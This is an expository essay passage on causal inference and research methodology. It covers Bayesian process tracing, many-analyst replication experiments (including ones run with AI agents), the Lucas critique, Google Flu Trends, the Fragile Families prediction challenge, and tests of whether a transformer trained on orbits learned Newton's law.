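| Share of all people | Trial alone | Trial and interviews, 10% figure | Trial and interviews, 50% figure |
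|---|---|---|---|
| Job only with the course | 20% to 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Job either way | 0% to 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Job only without the course | 0% to 40% | 25% | 10% |
| No job either way | 0% to 40% | 15% | 30% |

The last two columns use the same trial and the same interviews, and differ only in a belief about how employers talk, which is a simple piece of domain theory. A thousand more interviews like these would not show which belief is right, because a rate of 70% fits both equally well. This is the identification problem that Koopmans described for the market for a single good, applied to qualitative evidence.

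The choice also changes what the researchers can conclude about one person. A mention of the certificate makes it 96% likely that the course got this person the job if they use the 10% figure, but only 64% likely if they use the 50% figure.

Still, the trial does limit what the researchers can believe about the interviews. If more than 60% of employers mentioned certificates out of politeness, the course would have caused less than a third of the jobs, which the trial rules out. If the researchers keep the 90% figure and know nothing else about the politeness figure, they can say that the course caused between 33% and 78% of the jobs. This is a modest improvement on the trial's range of 33% to 100%. Humphreys and Jacobs count this kind of correction among the main benefits of their method, because researchers update the assumptions behind each kind of evidence along with the answer.

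### Learning what a clue is worth

In *Integrated Inferences* (2023), Humphreys and Jacobs try to avoid asking researchers for clue probabilities. The researcher instead writes down a causal model, specifying what can affect what and how likely each pattern of influence is. The clue probabilities follow from the model, which the researcher can update on a large set of cases before using it on a single one.

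Their online guide demonstrates this with simulated data. One example, in the chapter *Mixing methods*, has 20,000 cases in which a treatment works through an intermediate step. The treatment raises the probability of the step by 50 percentage points, and the step raises the probability of success by 50 points, so the true effect is 25 points. But cases that would have succeeded anyway are also more likely to get the treatment, and a plain regression gives an effect of 62 points. When the intermediate step is observed in only 100 of the cases, the model's estimate is almost as close to the truth as when it is observed in all 20,000. In another example, 1,000 cases show clearly that a treatment works but not by which of two routes, and detailed data on 20 of them are enough to identify the route.

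These are impressive gains from a small amount of fieldwork. But in the first example the researchers assumed that the treatment works only through the step and that no hidden cause affects the step, and the simulation made both assumptions true. An analyst of schooling might reason the same way about skills and diplomas, but would have to defend the assumption that schooling raises pay only through those two.

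*Mixing methods* also tests the calculation without such assumptions, using 2,000 simulated cases in which a treatment again works only through an intermediate step. Analysts who allow for every possible link and every hidden cause estimate a 50% probability that the treatment caused a particular success. This is the same as before they saw any data, whether or not the step occurred in that case. If they know that the treatment was assigned at random, the estimate becomes 86% when the step occurred and 53% when it did not. The correct answer when the step did not occur is zero, because the treatment works only through that step, but the analysts had not assumed this.

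So a clue can be useless to someone with neither an experiment nor a theory. This is a problem for the common advice that researchers who cannot run an experiment should study cases closely instead. Another chapter of the guide, *Process tracing*, acknowledges that a causal model makes a researcher's assumptions explicit but does not justify them.

### Weighing evidence in decibels

Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, also rely on Bayes's rule, but they do without types and causal models. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, ask researchers to write out rival explanations in ordinary words, imagine living in a world where each is true, and judge how much more expected a piece of evidence would be in one world than in another. They measure its weight in decibels:

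$$\text{weight} = 10\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid H_1)}{P(\text{evidence}\mid H_2)}$$

Evidence that is ten times as likely under the first explanation as under the second weighs 10 decibels, and evidence a thousand times as likely weighs 30. Researchers can add the weights together, as long as they judge each new piece of evidence in light of the earlier ones. For comparison, a 3-decibel change in sound is barely noticeable, and 30 decibels is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. Fairfield and Charman regard about 30 as decisive. The general's letter is six times as likely if the explanation is true, so it weighs only about 8. Fairfield and Charman think Van Evera's named tests are unnecessary because evidence differs only in strength.

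Their main example is a tax subsidy for the rich that Chile abolished in 2005, after the right-wing opposition had defended it for years. Fairfield thinks the opposition gave way because its presidential candidate had complained about inequality during the campaign, and the president publicly challenged him to act on it. One rival explanation is that Chile's stable party system encourages compromise. Another is that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005 because they held fewer qualifying assets.

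Informants in the government told Fairfield that the government had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had given up each time because the right resisted. The party system had not changed since, so if it explained the compromise, the compromise should have come earlier. Fairfield and Charman count this evidence as 30 decibels against the party-system explanation but only 3 against the other rival, which also allows for earlier resistance. The former president and a finance ministry official then told Fairfield that the inequality argument had left the right no choice. Fairfield and Charman count their testimony as 10 decibels against each rival.

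The totals are 40 and 13 decibels, or odds of about 10,000 to 1 and 20 to 1. If the three explanations start out equally probable, Fairfield's ends up with a probability of about 95%. (The full analysis uses six pieces of evidence and one more rival.) The party-system explanation is very unlikely on any reasonable numbers. The other comparison depends mostly on interviews with two politicians, whose story flatters their own government. Fairfield and Charman took this into account and settled on 10 decibels because they trusted the informants. A reader who thinks the informants would have said the same thing whichever explanation was true would replace the 10 with 0, which leaves odds of only 2 to 1.

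The first piece of evidence concerns earlier years and is not a step in the process that led to the 2005 reform, so some writers on process tracing would exclude it. Fairfield and Charman accept any evidence that one explanation makes more likely than another does. That seems right, since the first piece is by far the strongest evidence here against the party-system explanation.

They also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals, not just with the possibility that it is false. If police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene, the glove is weak evidence when the alternative is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it, and strong evidence when the alternative is a stranger. Humphreys and Jacobs answer in *Bayesian Answers* that "guilty" and "not guilty" cover all the possibilities, so the calculation is valid with just those two. It is, but the probability of finding the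 glove if the suspect is innocent is an average over everyone else who might have done it, so the detective still has to list the rivals to work it out. If the probability is 50% for the ex-spouse and 1% for a stranger, the average is about 26% when the two are equally likely to be the killer and about 6% when the stranger is nine times likelier.

The two pairs disagree most about causal models. Fairfield and Charman doubt that anybody can write one for rich interviews. They estimate that an informant could give about $10^{200}$ different three-sentence answers to a question. Sorting these into a few categories in advance discards the tone, the speaker and the context, any of which may change how strong the evidence is. In a 2022 symposium on Fairfield and Charman's later book, Jacobs replied that writing down a model opens a researcher's beliefs to criticism, even if they are subjective,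 and stops the researcher from using conflicting beliefs to interpret different clues.

Jacobs also asked how widely Fairfield and Charman's conclusions apply. They had used evidence from the Philippines and Vietnam to compare explanations of protest against dictatorships throughout Southeast Asia, and they added up the weights of the evidence without regard to which country each piece came from. Jacobs thought this reasoning would make them as sure about Thailand as about the two countries they had studied. Fairfield and Charman answered that this follows only if every hypothesis says that the same cause operates everywhere. If one rival holds that religious and nationalist leaders mattered in the Philippines and Vietnam but economic decline mattered elsewhere, evidence from those two countries cannot count against it. This is a good answer, but it requires the researcher to think of that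 rival. In practice, Humphreys and Jacobs's method seems better suited to many similar cases with a few standard clues, and Fairfield and Charman's to a single case with a lot of evidence.

### Invented precision

The obvious objection is that researchers make up the numbers. Fairfield and Charman themselves warn that numbers may disguise ambiguity with "false precision". A physicist can use a tested theory of the instrument to work out how likely each reading is, but there is no similar theory for a finance official's recollections. The work is also slow. Fairfield and Charman's appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases.

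One response is to replace the single number with a range or distribution of values, as Humphreys and Jacobs do. Fairfield and Charman point out that the researcher then has to invent the distribution. They add that only its average matters for one clue in one case, so a distribution that averages 0.05 gives the same answer as 0.05 exactly. The distribution makes a difference when there are many cases to learn from, as in the training example, where the trial ruled out some of the possible figures.

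Another response is that researchers without numbers make the same judgements without stating them. A historian who writes that the general's letter "strongly suggests" a cause has also judged how often such letters turn up for other reasons. Fairfield and Charman think the calculation is most useful for locating a disagreement, and the Chilean case supports this, because a sceptic can point to the 10 decibels and say why they should be fewer. The calculation also helps when evidence is mixed. They have been studying the origin of COVID-19 and think a writer could tell a coherent story for either an animal source or a laboratory leak, but neither story would show readers how much more plausible it was than the other.

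Bennett supports the method but expects most researchers to use its logic informally, or to work out numbers for only a few important pieces of evidence. He would be surprised if anybody ever published a full calculation for a whole case. He has proposed experiments on whether groups estimate the probabilities better than individuals do, but notes that nobody has the true probabilities to check the estimates against. Putting numbers on an argument may therefore make it easier to criticise without making it more accurate. A researcher can at least show how the conclusion changes with the figures, as the two columns for the training course do, and a single percentage without such a comparison deserves little trust.

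Sirus Bouchat, another contributor to the symposium, objected that quantitative researchers mostly distrust how qualitative researchers choose their cases and record what they see, and that Bayes's rule cannot correct for a bad sample of interviews. Fairfield and Charman replied that a Bayesian can allow for doubtful evidence by asking how likely an informant would be to make a statement if it were true and if it were false. This works better for informants who lie than for researchers who interviewed only one side, because readers of the calculation see only the evidence the researcher chose to include.

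### Two cultures and their questions

In *A Tale of Two Cultures* (2012), Gary Goertz and James Mahoney argued that qualitative and quantitative political scientists use different logics. Quantitative researchers, they wrote, start from a cause and estimate its average effect using probability. Qualitative researchers start from an outcome, such as a particular revolution, and ask what caused it, relying mainly on logic and set theory. Goertz and Mahoney wanted each group to understand the other and did not think one should absorb the other.

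Humphreys and Jacobs accept in *Introduction* that the two cultures exist but deny that they differ deeply. The training course example supports their view. The average effect, 20 points, answers the first group's question. The share of trained people's jobs that the course caused, 75% on one set of beliefs, answers the second group's. These are different estimands, and giving one as the answer to the other question would be badly wrong, but both are calculated from the same four shares by the same arithmetic.

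Fairfield and Charman explain the cultures differently. They think that most quantitative researchers use frequentist statistics, in which a probability describes how often something happens in repeated trials, while qualitative researchers reason like Bayesians without knowing it. On their account, this is why *Designing Social Inquiry* annoyed so many people. It told researchers, for instance, to test a theory only on data that had not suggested it. Historians constantly revise their explanations as they read, and Bayes's rule allows this because it gives a document the same weight whether it is read before or after the theory is formed. But anyone can tailor a theory to fit the documents in hand. Fairfield and Charman reply that an elaborate theory should start with a lower probability, since there are so many possible elaborate theories. That is sound in principle, but no one can say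 how much lower, so it is still useful to test the theory on new documents.

Set-theoretic methods are harder to include in a single calculation. The best known is qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s. It looks for conditions, or combinations of conditions, that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Suppose revolutions happened in five of twenty countries where the state had collapsed and in none of eighty others. A researcher using regression would conclude that collapse raises the chance of revolution by 25 percentage points. A researcher using Ragin's method would conclude that collapse was necessary for revolution but not sufficient, which seems closer to what a historian wants to know.

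A probability model can represent this too. If collapse is unrelated to whatever else causes revolutions, then in Humphreys and Jacobs's terms 25% of countries are beneficial cases, 75% are chronic, and none are destined or adverse. The model can also handle an exception. If a sixth revolution is found in a country whose state had not collapsed, the strict claim of necessity is false. Users of Ragin's method then usually report that the condition was present in five of six revolutions and decide whether that is close enough. To decide sensibly, they need to know the probability that somebody misclassified the sixth country.

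Probability does not replace the degrees of membership in Ragin's later work on fuzzy sets. A researcher may give a country a membership of 0.7 in the set of rich countries, which does not mean that the country has a 70% chance of being rich. Two economists who know all its accounts may still disagree about the 0.7, because they disagree about what "rich" covers. Bayes's rule handles uncertainty about facts, and Fairfield and Charman treat a vague category as something to define more exactly before the calculation starts. Humphreys and Jacobs likewise set aside most questions of measurement and admit that turning qualitative material into numbers loses some of it. Their method therefore does not answer the interpretive researchers' objection.

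## Whether analysts' assumptions change the answer

In the invented training course, one belief about how politely employers talk lowered the estimated share of jobs caused by the course from 75% to 50%. Real analysts make dozens of such assumptions, and Breiman showed that quite different models can fit the same data about equally well. If the data alone determined the answer, competent people with the same data and the same question would agree. Several groups have tested this by giving one data set to many teams.

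### Red cards

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards, which send a player off for the rest of the match, to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 men in the top leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and included how many matches each player had shared with each referee and how many red cards that referee had given him. Two people who didn't know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs. The teams, with 61 analysts in all, worked separately, then commented on one another's methods without seeing the results, and could revise their own methods.

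The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone made no difference. Their estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. If the lightest-skinned players got red cards in 4 of every 1,000 matches, a ratio of 1.31 would mean that the darkest-skinned players got them in a little over 5 of every 1,000. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to get more red cards, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

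The teams differed most visibly in which variables they controlled for, using 21 different sets. Every team controlled for the number of matches, but the only other variable included in more than half of the analyses was the player's position. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs about referees and their colleagues' ratings of their methods did not explain the differences in their results.

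The range from 0.89 to 2.93 overstates the disagreement. Twenty of the 29 estimates lie between 1.18 and 1.48, and the highest had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, so wide that it rules out almost nothing. Counting significant results is misleading too. One team's estimate of 1.03 was significant because its interval was very narrow, while another's estimate of 1.21 was not. But a newspaper reader who saw only one team's article would have read either that referees are probably biased or that nobody had found good evidence of it.

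### Immigration and the welfare state

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger experiment and tried to find out where the disagreement came from. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the well-known claim that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received immigration figures and survey data from 31 countries, with answers to six questions about whether government should provide things like pensions, health care and jobs.

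Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 models. A little over half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the claim predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The teams also had to state their conclusions, and some gave separate ones for two measures of immigration, making 89 in all. They rejected the claim in 54, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that these data could not test it.

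The organisers listed 166 decisions behind the models, such as which countries to include, and tested how well the 107 made by at least three teams predicted the estimates. The recorded design choices explained 2.6% of the variance. The researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that researchers make a "hidden universe" of small decisions that they hardly notice.

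The low percentage is weaker evidence for hidden decisions than it looks. Once the data are fixed, the analyst's code determines the estimate, so differences between estimates must come from analysts' choices. But the effect of one choice may depend on others. Adding the 2016 survey might lower the estimate in a model of all 31 countries and raise it in a model of western Europe, and an analysis that gives the 2016 survey one average effect would miss both effects. Breznau and colleagues' benchmark suggests that this happened. They had a computer run 2,304 models built from 23 decisions, all of them known, and those decisions still explained only about 16% of the variance.

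In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. Immigration could mean the share of foreigners in a country or the number arriving each year, and someone who resents paying for immigrants' unemployment benefits may still want good pensions. Engzell added that most estimates were close to zero, as in the study the teams first reproduced, and that much of the variation was among models from the same team. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total. They think this is enough to matter because the teams drew opposing conclusions and readers mostly remember an article's conclusion. Both points seem right, since the teams' estimates differed less than the experiment's headline suggests, but the teams disagreed a good deal about what the estimates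 mean.

The same thing happens outside social science. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans, and no two teams prepared the scans in the same way. Published findings have held up better when researchers started from the original analysis and altered it. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports such checks on 110 articles. In these checks, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median estimate was 99% of its original size. People who start from somebody else's model probably change less than people who start from raw data.

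### Do researchers find what they favour?

Before the immigration teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be relaxed or made tougher. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to sort the 71 teams into 31 that favoured immigration, 31 moderate ones and 9 with at least one member who opposed it. The average estimate was 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for the moderate teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. These gaps are small compared with the spread of all the estimates, the middle 80% of which ran from −0.071 to 0.052. But after adjusting for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams.

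They traced about two-thirds of it to combinations of five choices, including whether to measure immigration as a share or a flow and whether to merge the six survey questions into one score. They think this also explains why the original analysis found no effect of the researchers' views. That analysis compared teams while holding their model choices fixed, so it would miss any effect that researchers' politics had through their choice of model.

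The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had given each disciplinary category its own baseline. Four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis were each alone in their category, so the baseline absorbed their results and they had no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted towards the estimate, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment calls for a correction.

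A finding that appears or disappears depending on how four teams are coded is weak, whether or not "error" is the right word. The two sides also tested its robustness and got opposite answers. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant effect in three of them, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Each side chose which versions were reasonable. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the data also could not have shown that researchers' views make no difference.

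### Whether the question was too vague

Auspurg and Brüderl had earlier made a broader criticism in a 2021 reanalysis of the red-card data. They thought the 29 teams disagreed mainly because the organisers had given them an unclear question. Some teams took it to mean the plain difference in red cards between dark- and light-skinned players, which requires no control variables. Most wanted to know whether referees treat a player differently because of his skin colour, so they had to allow for other differences, such as defenders getting more red cards than strikers. Others looked for the combination of variables that best accounted for red cards, and a few tried unusual techniques to see what they would find.

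The sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart want researchers to define the estimand apart from any model, by stating a quantity for each unit and the population to average it over. For discrimination by referees, the unit could be one player in one match. The quantity would be the difference in his chance of a red card if the referee saw him as dark-skinned rather than light-skinned, with everything he did on the pitch the same. The population could be every match in the data. Nobody observes both chances for the same player, so an analyst also needs an identifying assumption about football, for instance that dark- and light-skinned players of the same age, build and position foul equally often.

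Auspurg and Brüderl defined the question as one about discrimination, listed the control variables that seemed defensible for it, and ran all 486 combinations. Every odds ratio was above 1, the median was 1.28, and the standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. Much of that difference comes from two teams with estimates near 2.9. Without them, the original teams' standard deviation is about 0.18. Auspurg and Brüderl also used a single type of regression and chose the list of controls themselves, so their design guaranteed some of the agreement. The ten original teams that clearly asked about discrimination are a fairer comparison. Their standard deviation was 0.10, which suggests that the vagueness of the original question caused part of the spread.

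*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) directly tested how much analysts' choices matter by having 146 teams answer the same question three times, with more of the analysis decided for them each time. The teams estimated how DACA, an American programme that lets some people who arrived illegally as children stay and work, affected the chance that an eligible person had a full-time job. When teams worked freely, the middle half of their estimates covered a range of 3.1 percentage points. The range grew to 4.0 points when the organisers prescribed a research design, largely because teams did not follow the instructions closely. It fell to 2.4 points when the organisers also supplied cleaned data.

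Agreeing on the question and the design did little to reduce the spread, which fell by about a quarter only when everybody used the same cleaned data. Critics who blame vague questions can reply that the exact question may have prevented a much larger spread at the outset, since the experiment did not include a vague version for comparison. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a well-defined estimand is enough to make analysts agree.

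### AI agents as analysts

Since early 2026, researchers have repeated these experiments with AI agents, here language models that read a data set, write and run their own code, and report a conclusion. Agents are cheap enough to run hundreds of times, and an experimenter can change one thing about them while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with human analysts.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) comes closest to testing the point about estimands. Each AI agent received a data set, a hypothesis and an estimand fixed in advance. On all three data sets, the agents' effect sizes still varied widely, and separate runs often led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The agents chose different control variables, types of regression and ways of pooling the years. Their answers also varied with the underlying model and with how the experimenters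 framed the prompt.

Poor work does not seem to be the main reason. According to *ForkSCOPE (2026)*, 86% of the agents' reports in one such experiment passed a check by a separate AI reviewer. Even among those that passed, the experimenters could steer the results by choosing the AI model and the persona it was told to adopt. Someone who wants a particular answer could therefore run a hundred competent analyses and publish the one they like. Borjas and Breznau warn that AI makes this kind of search much easier.

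In *When AI Analysts Disagree (2026)*, 150 agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, tested six hypotheses about the quality of trading in a large American share fund. They disagreed about as much as human teams do. Much of the disagreement was between different models, because each model tended to use particular measures. A researcher who runs a single model many times will therefore see too little variation, and may mistake a result that depends on that model's choice of measures for a robust finding.

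AI agents have also analysed the red-card data. For *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science (2026)*, three data scientists scored how strongly each of the 29 original human reports answered yes. Of these reports, 76% were on the "yes" side, compared with 86% of the agents' analyses. The humans' scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agents' fell into two tight clusters, one a moderate yes and the other a weak no. Agents seem to analyse the data in fewer different ways than people do.

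### Choices that are theories and choices that are not

All these experiments show that results depend on the analyst's choices. Whether this supports the claim that statistics contains a theory of its subject depends on what the choices were about.

Some of the assumptions were about the subject itself. Ten of the red-card teams had held the player's club or league constant, and in Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis, including the club lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average. If clubs teach different styles of play, an analyst looking for discrimination should compare players at the same club. If referees' bias affects which clubs a player can join, the same comparison may hide some of the bias or distort it. To decide, the analyst has to know something about how clubs recruit and train players, and talking to a few coaches and scouts might help more than running another regression. Likewise,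 whether to measure immigration by the share of foreigners or the yearly number of arrivals depends on what the analyst believes people react to.

Other choices were statistical. Some red-card teams used Poisson models, which are designed for counts, and others used logistic regression. The two methods make different assumptions, but not about referees. The median odds ratio was 1.36 for the Poisson models and 1.34 for logistic regression.

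Other differences involved no theory. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) describes language models that had to pick out the first record of each kind from a table. When several records shared a date, the result depended on how the program sorted them. Breznau and colleagues found coding mistakes when they reran the teams' programs, and correcting them changed some teams' results. A spread of answers combines all these differences, so its size cannot show how much domain theory an analysis contains.

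Agreement among analysts can be just as hard to interpret, because they may all share the same assumption or lack the same information. All the red-card analysts used skin-tone ratings from the same two people, and none of them knew how many minutes each player had played. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that an unrecorded factor with a correlation of only 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. If darker-skinned players played more of each match, all 486 of Auspurg and Brüderl's regressions could be wrong in the same direction.

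## Whether prediction can do without explanation

Breiman would settle a dispute among analysts by testing whose model best predicts cases not used to fit it. Few people deny that a model without domain theory can do well on this test while the world stays as it is. The two sides disagree about whether its predictions remain accurate when the world or policy changes, and about whether accurate prediction amounts to knowing how something works.

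Distribution shift is a change in the world that makes new data differ systematically from the data used to fit a model. Some shifts change only the mix of cases, $P(x)$. If a hospital starts to see more older patients but the risk at each age stays the same, a model fitted to enough older patients will still predict well. Other shifts change the relation between the inputs and the outcome, $P(y\mid x)$. If a new drug halves the risk at every age, the earlier records don't reflect its effect, and a model that predicted risk perfectly for held-out patients will now predict twice the true risk for every patient.

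### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a policy change tends to cause the second kind of shift. Governments were using large statistical models to compare policies, and those models often forecast the next few quarters well. Lucas objected that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations that describe their behaviour.

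Suppose that unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected. If $u$ is the unemployment rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent, let

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For decades inflation has varied around 2% without any pattern, so people expect 2%. An analyst who has no data on expectations will find that $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$, where $u$ is unemployment and $\pi$ is inflation, both in percent. This equation will predict any held-out year from those decades. A government then raises inflation to 6% in the hope of cutting unemployment to 3%. This works at first, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

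The tax in Koopmans's market left the buyers' and sellers' equations unchanged. Here the analyst's equation itself changes, because it implicitly includes an expectation. Lucas wanted economists to build their models from things that policy does not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. That requires a lot of domain theory, which may also be wrong.

It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that his critique applied to actual equations. Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 that the usual test for it is likely to miss such shifts in short economic records.

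### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The official figures, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), usually arrive about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept 45 terms that matched well. With so many candidates, some terms unrelated to flu could match by chance. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of matching that closely, about fifty would. The engineers removed some obvious coincidences by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter.

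Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasonal pattern, and Google then revised the tool. The revised version overestimated flu levels by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, compared with official figures. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks after August 2011, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figure.

Part of the trouble was that Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as "cough". Somebody with a cold could easily end up reading about flu treatments, so the same amount of flu would produce more flu searches. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the tool's errors. This is good circumstantial evidence, but outsiders could not confirm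 that the changes caused the errors, because Google never published the 45 terms.

A simple forecast from old CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36% smaller than Google's. A forecast that combined those figures with Google's estimates, and corrected for the tool's recent mistakes, had an error 52% smaller than Google's, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), replying in *Twitter* to other researchers about their own analysis of the failure, say that the tool's problems are not inherent in work with big data.

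Fresh measurements showed how far the tool had drifted, so it could be repaired without a theory of influenza or of why people search. This favours Breiman's side wherever the outcome is known soon after the forecast. Lucas, however, was writing about governments considering untried policies, for which no such measurements exist.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predictions can also be poor when the world has not changed. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had published more than 750 articles from it. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 contest based on the study's data. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's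 birth to age nine, and six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The 160 teams, many of them using machine-learning methods, had to predict those outcomes for the other half.

The organisers scored each prediction $\hat y_i$ against the true outcome $y_i$ by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average among the families whose outcomes the teams had seen. A perfect prediction scores 1, and giving every family the average scores 0. The best scores were:

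| Outcome at age fifteen | Best score |
|---|---|
| Material hardship in the household | about 0.2 |
| Child's school grades | about 0.2 |
| Child's "grit", or perseverance | about 0.05 |
| Eviction | about 0.05 |
| Main carer losing a job | about 0.05 |
| Main carer taking job training | about 0.05 |

*Using LASSO to Assist Imputation and Predict Child Well-being* (Stanescu, Wang and Yamauchi) describes the winning entry for material hardship, an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Its mean squared error was 0.019, so its predictions typically missed by about 0.14. Predicting the average for every family would have missed by about 0.15.

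The scores for yes-or-no outcomes are harder to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that equal scores do not mean equal success, because 6% of families had been evicted while 23% of carers had taken job training. If a model's predicted risks of eviction are right on average, a score of 0.05 means that the average predicted risk was about 11% for evicted families and about 6% for the rest.

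The organisers also entered a plain regression with four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, whether she was married at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark, and many were worse. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and all the teams tended to fail on the same families.

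Both sides can use this result. Four variables chosen with domain knowledge gave predictions nearly as good as the best anyone made with thousands, but the theory accumulated in 750 articles had not made the outcomes predictable either. Salganik and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile that body of research with the poor predictions. Researchers may understand less than they think, or understanding may come from good descriptions and estimates of causes, which need not predict individual outcomes. Existing theories may also be correct but fail to explain why lives are so hard to predict.

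A low score is compatible with good knowledge of a cause. In the invented training course, training raised employment from 40% to 60%, a large effect for a social programme. If half the people had taken the course, an analyst who knew who had taken it and what its effect was could predict employment with an $R^2$ of only 0.04. So the contest is much better evidence against selling individual predictions to child-protection agencies than against the 750 articles.

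Salganik and some of the others who ran the contest later asked where the errors came from, partly by interviewing 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* separates learning error, which a better method or more families could reduce, from irreducible error, which no method can reduce because it depends only on the task.

A newer attempt to predict individuals' age at death from their basic social characteristics, using machine learning, did no better. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best method scored 0.013, and most of its predicted ages fell between 76 and 82. Richer records may help. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a network on detailed Danish registers of people's health and work, and it predicted who would die within four years better than life tables did. All these tests used new people from the same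 population and period, so they don't show how well the methods would predict after a reform or a recession.

### Orbits without gravity

Physicists know the law that governs planets' motion, so they can check whether a model has learned more than how to predict their positions. Kepler could predict where a planet would be from his ellipses, but he could not calculate the force on it. Newton's law gives both. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of the next position had an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

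Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network on small new tasks, because the way a learner extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. In Newton's physics, a planet's motion follows entirely from the masses, relative positions and velocities, so they invented 100 tasks whose answers depended only on those quantities. A network with a Newtonian bias should give similar answers for orbits that are nearly alike in these respects. This network often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for very different ones.

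They also retrained it to predict the force of gravity, which is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for a planet and a sun with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. With forces from 10,000 solar systems to learn from, it did no better at finding the law. A program that searches for formulas turned its answers into a different law for each of five samples. One of these was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance from the sun does not appear at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led the program to Newton's law every time.

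Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that retraining destroyed the structure that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. The sun had the same mass throughout the retraining data, so the network could fit the data while losing much of what it had encoded about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues left the network unchanged and fitted a single linear formula that reads the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training data, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the retrained network. The same kind of formula applied to the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the correlation came from the network's own processing. But the readings were still wrong by about 25% on average, so they only roughly approximate Newton's law.

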